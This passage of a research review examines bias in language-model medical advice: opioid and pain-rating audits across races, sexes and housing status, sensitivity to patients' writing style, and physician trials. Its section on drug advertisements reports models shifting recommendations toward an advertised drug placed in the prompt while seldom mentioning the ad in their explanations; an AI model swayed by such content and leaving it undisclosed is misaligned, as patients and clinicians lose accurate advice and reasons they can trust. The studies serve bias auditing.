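Hoffman and colleagues examined whether medical trainees' beliefs about Black people's bodies contribute to the racial gap in pain treatment. They asked 222 white American medical students and junior doctors to judge 11 false statements, such as that Black people's skin is thicker than white people's or that their blood clots faster. About half rated at least one statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. A quarter of the junior doctors rated the claim about skin this way.

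Each trainee also read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a white patient. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medication. The researchers judged these recommendations against the answers of ten experienced doctors, most of whom would have prescribed an opioid in both cases.

Trainees with more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient. Trainees with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point *higher*, and their treatment choices did not differ significantly by race. (The treatment result is fragile. It just misses significance in a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.)

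The effects of race in the two groups of trainees largely cancelled out, so race had no significant effect on the average pain rating or treatment choice. A language model could also show no average difference without being fairer than these trainees, so that result on a few written cases is weak evidence that the model is free of the bias seen in hospitals.

### The first tests of language models

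*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) provides 55 cases for testing whether a model's decisions about pain medication depend on the patient's race or sex. In 50 of them, a doctor should offer an opioid. The cases cover cancer pain, pain after surgery and other pain. Each ends with a question about whether to offer a particular drug and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high.

The researchers gave these 50 cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3 with eight different patients, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. Every prompt stated the patient's race and sex and used a first name common in that group. To avoid the randomness of counting sampled answers, the researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "No".

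GPT-3's average probability of refusing pain relief was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men, the highest and lowest of the eight groups. Logé and colleagues describe this as Black women being 7% more likely to be refused. The absolute difference is 1.8 percentage points, or about two extra refusals per 100 patients if GPT-3 sampled its answers according to these probabilities. At a temperature of zero, where it always gives the most probable answer, it would refuse no one, because the probability of "No" stayed below 50% for every patient.

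The difference was still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and its direction matches the evidence on doctors. However, the type of pain had a larger effect than who the patient was. GPT-3's average probability of refusing was 29.1% for short-term pain without cancer and 22.4% for long-term cancer pain. GPT-2 showed a different pattern, mostly disadvantaging Asian men. Both models predate the training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory answers, so the result has little bearing on current models.

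### GPT-4 and Gemini

Three years later, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, used the records of 40 real patients with abdominal pain, back pain, headache or muscle and joint pain. They made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, and asked GPT-4 and Gemini to rate the pain and recommend treatment. (The lead author is not the Young of Young and Matthews.)

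Race and sex did not influence the recommendations of either GPT-4 or Gemini. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's, even though Gemini rated pain lower. The abstract states that Gemini was more likely to rate pain as "severe", but the odds ratio it gives, 0.57, means the opposite. *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, a summary from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, confirms that GPT-4 most often chose "severe" and Gemini "moderate".

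Young and colleagues conclude that language models may help doctors to treat patients equitably, but 40 patients is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Young and Matthews point out that the study did not measure how often the models changed their answers when given the same prompt again, and that it is unknown how large a difference the study could have detected.

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) repeated the experiment on trainees, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in the trainees' place. The models were told to answer as trainees of the same age, sex and year of training as the original participants. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements about race and GPT-4 endorsed 9%, compared with 12% for the real trainees. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race.

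Deb and Rodman also report that models that express false beliefs underestimate Black patients' pain. This claim is weaker because their analysis combined the models' ratings with those of the trainees, and Hoffman and colleagues had already found this pattern in the trainees. When Deb and Rodman analyzed the ratings of each model and the trainees separately, they found no significant differences.

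### More opioids for homeless patients

In March 2025, some of the Mount Sinai researchers behind the large emergency audit published a preprint, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases and two doctors checked them. Each case had 34 versions, one unlabelled and 33 with labels for race, sexuality, gender identity, income, housing and combinations of these. Each model answered ten questions about every version, for a total of 3.4 million answers.

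One question asked for a treatment on an eight-step scale from no medication to high-dose opioids. Others asked for the patient's risk of addiction, risk of seeking drugs and likelihood of following instructions, and the researchers combined these into a risk score. These are some of the results for patients without cancer:

| Label | Odds of an opioid recommendation (unlabelled = 1) | Change in risk score (unlabelled = 2.84) |
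|---|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.73 | +1.19 |
| Homeless | 1.64 | +1.45 |
| White and homeless | 1.61 | +1.40 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 | +0.04 |
| Low income | 0.78 | +0.51 |

According to the abstract, homeless, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients often got more or stronger opioids "despite being labeled as high risk by the same models". This is true of homeless patients, but the risk score for Black gay and lesbian patients barely rose. The odds are also similar for Black and white homeless patients, so most of the effect comes from housing. The article gives no odds ratio for patients labelled only as Black.

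The published odds ratio of 1.73 makes the change in recommendations sound larger than it was. Among patients without cancer, the models recommended opioids for 37.7% of those with no label and 41.0% of those labelled Black and homeless, a gap of about three percentage points. Those rates give an odds ratio of only 1.15. The published figure is higher, probably because the statistical model compares versions of the same case. The illness determines the recommendation in most cases, so a label has a strong effect on a few borderline cases but little effect on the overall rate. Among cancer patients, the rates were 79.5% and 84.8%. The abstract also mentions rates above 90%, which presumably come from single models, since the highest average across the ten models was 84.8%.

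Omar and colleagues write that these patterns "diverged from standard guidelines". But they compared each labelled patient with the unlabelled one so that they would not need a correct answer, and did not score individual answers against a guideline. They note that about 46–49% of people with a new cancer diagnosis get an opioid prescription within two years, far below the models' 80%. However, every patient in the study's cases was in pain, which isn't true of many people with a new diagnosis.

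Omar and colleagues' better argument is that the models treated risk inconsistently. The models rated homeless patients as more likely to misuse opioids and recommended opioids to them more often, without a matching increase in follow-up. For low-income patients, a higher risk score came with fewer opioids. If risk is a reason to recommend fewer opioids or monitor a patient more closely, it should apply to both groups. The researchers suggest that the models may associate homelessness with a history of opioid use, but they did not test this.

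### Seventeen models and 1,386 comparisons

Young and Matthews began their November 2026 audit with a pilot in which four small models assessed six new cases. Each case stated the patient's own pain score, such as "Rates pain 9/10". When asked for their own assessment of the pain, two models repeated the patient's score every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers.

A model that copies the patient's own pain score cannot show bias in its rating. This weakens the 2025 preprint's conclusion that the differences in treatment don't stem from how the models perceive pain. The preprint reports nearly identical pain scores for all groups, but its cases also stated the patient's own score. Copying may still benefit patients. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of others, compared with the patients' own ratings.

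Young and Matthews therefore replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg. In the main audit, they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons before answering. All 24 answered the six new cases, and 17 of them also answered the 50 *Q-Pain* cases, for a total of 58,080 responses. The researchers signalled race and sex with a label in one condition and with only a name in the other, although the pronouns in the *Q-Pain* cases still revealed the patient's sex. They compared each of the other patients with a white man who had the same illness.

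None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. However, 672 of them could not have done so, because they used only the six new cases, and the smallest possible p-value with six cases is 2/64, or about 0.03. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the 714 comparisons on *Q-Pain*.

Equivalence tests on the *Q-Pain* cases gave a much firmer result for pain ratings than for opioids:

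| Answer | Differences shown to be small | Margin needed to cover all 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0–10) | 237 of 238 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 of 238 within 10 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose | 222 of 238 within 10 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

A difference of a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale is too small to matter to a patient, but a gap of 10 percentage points in who gets an opioid is large enough to matter, and it is larger than many of the gaps in human care. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid in at least 95% of answers, which suggests that the decision was rarely in doubt and bias had little chance to change it.

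Six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons within a configuration. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The other four differences were in pain ratings, which were 0.15 to 0.17 points higher for Black patients.

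When prompts labeled the patient's race, the average pain rating was higher for Black patients than for white patients in 15 of the 17 configurations, usually by a few hundredths of a point. When names signaled race instead, it was higher in 12. Young and Matthews suggest that developers' training makes models more careful when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this. Pain ratings showed no consistent difference between women and men.

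### The same patient, different models

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. These are the answers for the white man on the *Q-Pain* cases, with his race and sex stated:

| Configuration | Opioid offered | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 4-bit | 74% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit | 76% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% |
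| gpt-oss 120B, high reasoning effort | 89% | 16% |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | 97% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% |

The high-dose rate ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Within any one configuration, the largest difference in that rate between the white man and another patient was just under 10 percentage points.

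A single model's answers also changed with its settings. When DeepSeek and gpt-oss reasoned more, they rated the pain higher but offered opioids less often. The two copies of Gemma 3 store the same parameters using different numbers of bits, and the 16-bit copy recommended the high dose about five times as often as the other. The number of bits may not be the cause, because the copies also ran on different software and the prompt was formatted differently.

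A hospital that audits one configuration therefore can't assume that another is safe, even if both have the same model name. The variation could also create inequality that no audit of a single model would detect. If clinics in poor areas used a model that recommends opioids for 74% of such patients, and clinics in rich areas used one that recommends them for 99%, patients in the two areas would get different care even though each model treated everyone alike.

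### Is a low-dose opioid the right answer?

One clinician with four years of medical experience provided the correct answers in *Q-Pain*. According to Young and Matthews, the correct answer in all 50 cases is to offer the opioid at the low dose. Two other doctors reviewed a random selection of cases. They checked whether each case was realistic, coherent and detailed enough for a decision, but not whether the clinician's answer was right.

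Full agreement with this answer ranged from 5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 85% for DeepSeek without reasoning. These scores don't rank the models by medical quality, because Logé and colleagues designed both doses to be acceptable. A model that always chose the high dose would score 0% without making a mistake by their standard, while a program that printed "yes, low dose" for every patient would score 100%. Because an opioid is appropriate in every case, the test also can't show whether a model would withhold one when it should.

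The task is also much narrower than the decision a doctor makes with a guideline. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) reprints a *Q-Pain* case about a 52-year-old whose back and leg pain began several years ago and has recently worsened. Ibuprofen and other over-the-counter painkillers haven't helped, and the patient wants relief while considering surgery. The question is "Would you offer hydrocodone to Patient D?"

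Hirani and colleagues summarise the main US guideline, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its 2016 edition recommended other drugs and non-drug treatments before opioids. The CDC revised it in 2022, after reports that doctors had misapplied it and left patients with uncontrolled pain or severe withdrawal symptoms. The new edition also calls for action on racial gaps in access to opioids. For cancer pain, Omar and colleagues report that the American Society of Clinical Oncology's guideline encourages doctors to assess the patient's condition, other illnesses and milder options before choosing stronger drugs.

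The back pain case does not mention physiotherapy or any history of addiction. A doctor would ask about both before prescribing hydrocodone, but the models in the 2026 audit had to answer immediately in a fixed format. Their answers show whether they treat patients alike on a simplified question, but give very little evidence of whether they follow an opioid guideline.

### Why do the 2025 and 2026 results differ?

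The preprint reports large disparities and the later audit reports none that survived the study-wide correction, but their results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the preprint, the gap between unlabelled and Black homeless patients was three percentage points without cancer and five with it. Young and Matthews could rule out only differences in opioid offers larger than about 16 points, so they could easily have missed gaps of that size. Small differences were easier to detect in the preprint, which had 20 times as many cases as *Q-Pain* and pooled ten models.

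The studies also tested different patient groups. The preprint's strongest effects were for homelessness, but Young and Matthews didn't test homelessness, income or sexuality. On race, both studies point towards slightly more opioids or higher pain ratings for Black patients. Neither found the pattern seen in US hospitals, where Black patients get fewer opioids. The closest result to undertreatment was the preprint's lower rate for low-income patients.

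Other differences in design could matter too:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison patient | No group stated | White man |
| Opioid rate for that patient | 38% without cancer, 80% with it | 74% to 100% on *Q-Pain* |
| Treatment question | Choose from eight steps | Offer or refuse, low or high dose (*Q-Pain*) |
| Other questions | Nine, including addiction and drug-seeking risk | Pain rating and a short explanation |

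A label could more easily change the decision in the preprint's cases without cancer. Asking a model about addiction could also affect the treatment it recommends, if both questions come in the same conversation.

The wording of the question can also matter. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* describes a test with questions written to provoke bias, such as whether to refer patients over 85 for cancer pain "considering pain is a natural process with aging". Graders judged about a third of GPT-4o's answers to such questions biased. The cases in the other pain audits contained no such leading wording.

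Researchers have tested only some of these explanations. Young and Matthews changed the cases, the models, the reasoning settings and the way they signalled race, and none of these changes produced a clear disadvantage for Black patients. But the commercial models they tested were all small or older, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems. Omar and colleagues found that some of the opioid gaps were smaller in cancer patients than in patients with other pain.

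Neither team tested whether the comparison patient, the treatment scale or the questions about addiction explain the difference. Adding "homeless" to the *Q-Pain* cases would show whether the housing effect appears there too. Omar and colleagues have published their 1,000 cases, so other researchers could run them on newer models, with a white man as the comparison patient and the pain scores removed.

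## What besides the illness and the patient's group changes the advice?

A model can give different advice to two patients who have the same illness and belong to the same group. Its answer may depend on their spelling, on whether the user sounds like a doctor, or on an advertisement placed before the question. None of these factors are in clinical guidelines. Some of these factors also affect patients unequally, since people who know little English or rarely use a keyboard make more mistakes in their messages.

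### Spelling, tone and layout

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how the form of a patient's message affects advice. They used 61 invented cancer patients, each with a question for the clinic, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language hesitant or dramatic, and added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces. They also put the text entirely in capitals or lower case.

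Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med) answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then read the answers and recorded whether each one advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have something like a lab test. The researchers also sent the original messages again and compared the results with the changes that this alone produced. These are some of their figures on managing at home, in percentage points above that instability floor:

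| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average given for all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 |

The paper's figures don't support the 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home reported in the MIT News article on the study (Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). The 7% is the increase in answers that changed in either direction. Changes towards managing at home rose by about 5 points, and changes that went against a doctor's judgement rose by about 4.

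If about 7 points of answers changed and 5 of those moved towards home care, the rest moved the other way, and the net rise in home-care advice was only about 2 points. That figure is uncertain because the paper's averages don't match the plain averages of its nine rows, which would put the net rise near zero. Typing errors and hesitant language mostly moved answers on this question towards more care.

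The evidence of reduced care is stronger for the question of whether to see a clinician. Changes from "yes" to "no" rose by 3.8 points, while changes in either direction rose by only 2.8, so changes from "no" to "yes" must have become rarer. Because overall accuracy stayed about the same, a concordance score alone would not have shown this shift.

Under most of the alterations, models dropped the advice to see a clinician more often for women than for men, including when a doctor had judged that the patient should go. When the researchers added extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women. Advice about managing at home often changed more for men, but models more often told women to stay at home when they needed care.

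However, the women and men in this comparison were different patients with different illnesses, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Hiding a patient's gender may therefore not help much if the model infers it from the rest of the message, although those guesses could also depend on the illness.

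In another experiment, models had to diagnose patients in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, and in some versions they did so through a conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every alteration, even when only the capitalisation changed. It is odd that such different alterations had nearly the same effect. The models may have memorised the original exam questions and done worse on any text that looked different.

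Doctors seem to handle messy messages better than models do. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told Zewe that in follow-up work the same alterations did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides cases for comparing clinicians' and models' treatment choices when gender, style or format changes.

All four models in the MIT study are old, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to style. Writing style made little difference to the strongest models' diagnostic accuracy in Xia's test, but the test didn't cover advice on whether to seek care, which leaves more room for judgement than diagnosis does.

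### When patients tell their own story

Patients also include different things in their accounts than doctors do. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell each case from 1,000 US medical exam questions in three voices: a doctor's, a patient's concerned with money and work, and a patient's concerned with family, tradition and bodily metaphors. An automated check looked for every original fact in each retelling, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

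Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, answered 63.5% of the questions correctly when these were written in the doctor's voice. They got 54.6% right in the patients' money-and-work voice and 53.1% in the patients' family-and-tradition voice, which amounts to 26% more wrong answers on average. Every model did worse with the patients' voices, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

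In one case, the doctor's version states that a patient with dementia has no hallucinations, while the patient's version reads "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the doctor's version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations. These models seem to have mistaken the patient's denial for a symptom.

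The voice may not be the only cause of the gap. The patients' retellings were more than twice as long as the doctor's, often left the age vague, and usually added details such as a home remedy. Gemini also wrote them at a higher temperature. When Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences, the gap was just as large for the shorter retellings, and it was still 6.5 points on 106 questions where the patients stated their age and added little.

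In another 84 retellings, Gemini had pasted the whole original case after the patient's story. The models still did 6.8 points worse on these than on the doctor's version, so missing facts can't explain the whole gap, though the added story itself might. To isolate the effect of the voice, the researchers would need a neutral retelling of the same length, generated at the same sampling temperature, which they have not produced yet. The physicians also rated the patients' voices as less realistic than the doctor's, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models respond to any real community.

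### Can a model translate for the patient?

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies on the 11 models that could carry them all out:

| Method | Correct, doctor's voice | Correct, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore how the patient speaks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
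| Rewrite as a doctor's case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Telling a model to ignore how the patient speaks did little, much like the instructions to ignore race or income in earlier audits. Extracting the facts and rewriting the story both halved the gap, but only rewriting helped the patients. Extraction narrowed the gap by making all the answers worse, especially when the story was told in the doctor's voice.

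The form probably did worse because it lost information. It kept 72% to 73% of the facts in the patients' stories, while the rewritten cases kept 81% to 84%. It had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had tried, so a form with those fields might lose less.

Rewriting has a different risk, because the models tended to add details that a doctor's case usually contains. In 34% of the rewritten patient stories, they gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, typically off by eight years. In 19% to 29%, depending on the voice, they added a vital sign, lab value or dose that was not in the story. Singh and colleagues advise keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician, who could then notice a made-up blood pressure reading.

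### Doctor, relative or patient

A model's advice also depends on who is asking. Flathers and colleagues gave models the same mental health cases, presented as coming from a patient, a relative or a doctor. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of answers to doctors.

The treatments differed too. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. These are the shares of answers that recommended it:

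| Question | Doctor | Relative | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you recommend?" | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

Most of the models recommended the drug when the patient asked about medication, so they evidently associated it with the patient's description, but they didn't mention it otherwise. Twenty models never recommended it to patients in answer to the open question, yet they rated it +2.2 for patients and +2.0 for doctors' cases on a scale from −3 to +3.

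Doctors also got more detail than patients and relatives. When doctors asked about a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the models often named an antipsychotic to add if the first drug didn't work well enough. The models gave a dose in 80 of 211 such mentions to doctors, but in only 4 of 82 to patients and relatives.

Part of the difference may come from the wording of the cases. The doctor's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the relative's version named it in six and the patient's in seven. A model should be more cautious about naming drugs when the diagnosis is unclear. Lisdexamfetamine, for instance, is used to treat binge eating disorder but carries significant risks for people with bulimia, who also binge.

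Giving patients less detail about prescription drugs and referring them to a prescriber is reasonable, but the referral is less useful to people who ask a chatbot because they have no regular doctor. Patients also can't ask about a drug they never hear of. A model can't check who is typing, and if it guesses from the text, patients who know medical terms may get fuller advice than those who don't. Flathers and colleagues warn that such guesses are easy to manipulate and raise equity concerns.

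The models rarely told anyone which guideline they were following. NICE appeared in about 3% of answers, as did the initials of the American Psychiatric Association. Both were more common in answers to doctors (7%) than in answers to patients and relatives (under 1%). The models cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far more often, in 20% of answers, usually to say that it had approved or cleared something. FDA approval means that a company may market a drug for a condition, which is different from a guideline's advice on what to try first. (The researchers used American accounts, which may have made FDA references more common.)

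### Scoring without an answer key

Flathers and colleagues describe the models' recommendations without marking them right or wrong, except for a few treatments known to be harmful, such as lobotomy and conversion therapy. They argue that mental health experts often disagree about what suits a patient, and that the panel behind an answer key may not represent that disagreement. If researchers wait for a consensus, models will keep advising the public without anyone recording what they recommend.

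The results on anxiety give some support to this challenge to other researchers' concordance scores. In cases of generalised anxiety, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, a tranquilliser that can cause dependence. When asked to rate these drugs as first choices, the models scored them slightly below zero. But 539 of the 541 answers included a warning about dependence, a time limit, or a statement that the drug isn't a first choice.

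A strict scoring rule would count all 541 answers as wrong, and a lenient one would ignore the tranquilliser. Neither would measure whether the model explained when the drug is appropriate, which matters most here.

Flathers and colleagues had no set of correct answers to compare against, so they can show that models mention lisdexamfetamine to doctors more often than to patients, but not who gets the better advice. They acknowledge that their audit can't determine what models *should* recommend.

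Experts' disagreement also has limits. Even NICE's long list of first treatments for more severe depression does not include tranquillisers used alone. A list of acceptable treatments, with the conditions attached to each, would allow for most of the disagreement and still catch clear mistakes. Such a list takes a lot of expert time to write, but being unable to choose a single best answer easily is not a good reason to give up on scoring.

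### Drug advertisements

Drug companies have an interest in what chatbots recommend. OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to introduce advertising in ChatGPT, according to Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026). That November, Omar and colleagues published an experiment on drug advertisements, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

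The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the models chose one of four drugs for each patient. Each case appeared either alone or after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The advertisement described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it.

Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The share rose from 0% to 100% in four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

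The effect varied widely between developers' models. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. All 12 models were versions from February 2026, and their developers have released stronger ones since.

The researchers also tested advertisements for clearly inferior drugs and for supplements without good evidence. According to Shryock, the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of either. When advertisements did shift recommendations, the shift was often between drugs that were all appropriate for the patient. This is reassuring about safety, although it doesn't rule out a small increase in recommendations of worse treatments.

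A concordance score can't detect an advertisement's influence when the guideline allows all the drugs on offer. To detect it, a researcher has to run the same case with and without the advertisement and compare the model's choices.

Users would also struggle to notice the influence. The models' stated confidence didn't change, and when they explained their choices in free text, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of answers, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot also reports that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

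The experiment put the advertisement directly into the prompt. Advertisements that appear on the user's screen but not in the model's input can't influence its answer this way. Omar and colleagues also didn't measure whether the changed recommendations affect what doctors prescribe or what patients ask for.

### Brand names and private clinics

Marketing can also influence a model through its training text or through web pages it finds in a search. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favored familiar brands over other products with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially increased spending on medicines in a simulation. The cheap and expensive products would count as the same treatment under a guideline that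 names only the active ingredient.

Language models may use brand names more often with patients than with doctors. Flathers and colleagues found that when models named the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft in 17% of answers to doctors and 35% of answers to patients. When they mentioned lisdexamfetamine to patients and relatives, they gave only the brand name, Vyvanse, a third of the time. The models may use brand names because laypeople know them better, but a patient who learns only the brand name may not realise that a cheaper version could exist.

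When asked about apps, the models also recommended Headspace and Calm, two heavily funded apps, in all 19 cases. One case was a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier and who probably needed no treatment. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether the apps' popularity comes from deliberate marketing or from how often they appear in training text.

Private clinics can benefit in a similar way. In research described in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), six chatbots were asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Private clinics promote stem cell treatments for all three conditions, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers.

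Flathers and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Perlis in which a model's recommendations for depression changed even though the prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same. An auditor who records only the model's version and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of a change.

### How much does the recommended care cost?

Flathers and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *NEJM AI* by Aran and colleagues, which found that the care models recommended cost about three times as much as the care treating physicians chose.

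One reason may be that chatbots recommend tests too freely. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed conversations between patients and a chatbot. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution in 94.5% of cases, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. The chatbot usually raised these topics itself. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with developers' incentives, presumably because a developer is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test.

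A higher cost doesn't prove the extra care is wasteful, since some of the tests could find an illness the doctor missed. But a false alarm can lead to more scans or an unnecessary procedure, so a chatbot that doesn't warn of this risk leaves out something the patient needs to know.

Concordance scores can miss this problem too. Under CPGBench's lenient rule, for example, three unnecessary scans would not lower a reply's score. A patient with good insurance might not mind the scans, but an uninsured patient would have to pay for them or decide, without a doctor's help, which part of the advice to ignore.

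## What happens when doctors and patients act on the advice?

A model's advice affects a patient's care only if someone acts on it. Suppose a model gives wrong advice about 10% of men and 20% of women. If doctors accept half of the wrong advice and correct the rest, 5% of men and 10% of women get the wrong treatment, so the gap in care is half the gap in the advice. Now suppose another model's advice is always right, but doctors follow it for 90% of men and 70% of women. An audit of that model's advice would find no bias, but women could still get worse care.

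Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underuse means rejecting correct advice. The same doctor can do both, and a warning that makes doctors more sceptical may reduce overreliance but increase underuse.

### Chest pain in a white man and a Black woman

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors use a model's advice differently for different patients. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor describing chest trouble after a morning walk. Half were randomly assigned to see a white man and half a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Everyone read the same prepared advice for the first two questions and could ask ChatGPT anything for the last two.

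| Correct answers | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 47% | 63% |
| After the advice | 65% | 80% |

Much of the improvement came from the first question, where the right answer was full-dose aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Only 12% of the doctors chose this at first. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week.

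Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice made doctors more accurate without introducing or worsening bias. But the experiment gave the model little opportunity to introduce any, since on half the questions the advice was the same text for both patients. It didn't reduce the existing gap either. The doctors did about 15 points worse for the white man both before and after. (An earlier study with the same videos had found doctors biased in a different way, and Goh and colleagues don't know why their result differs. They suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.)

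Both groups of doctors improved by about the same number of points, but those who saw the Black woman corrected a larger share of their mistakes. They started with 37% of their answers wrong and fixed nearly half of these, while doctors who saw the white man started with 53% wrong and fixed about a third. With about 100 answers for each patient, this difference could easily be chance. A test for a difference in improvement gave *p* = 0.88, but with 25 doctors in each group, this doesn't show that the improvement was equal.

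The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without advice, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone. ChatGPT's advice varied when Goh and colleagues tried the case again in May 2024. It sometimes recommended the stress test, the same mistake most of the doctors had made.

### Right advice that doctors don't use

A larger trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested open-ended decisions about what to do next for a patient. It ran from November 2023 to April 2024 with 92 US doctors, who worked through five cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts had agreed on a scoring rubric for each case beforehand.

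The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review. They also took about two minutes longer per case, which may account for part of the gain. Goh and colleagues note that the doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

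Doctors gained even less on diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from October 2026, describes a separate trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. Some may have rejected correct suggestions because they contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked poor questions and never received the correct suggestion. Training doctors to trust the model more would help only in the first case, and it would do harm whenever the model was wrong.

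### Wrong advice that doctors accept

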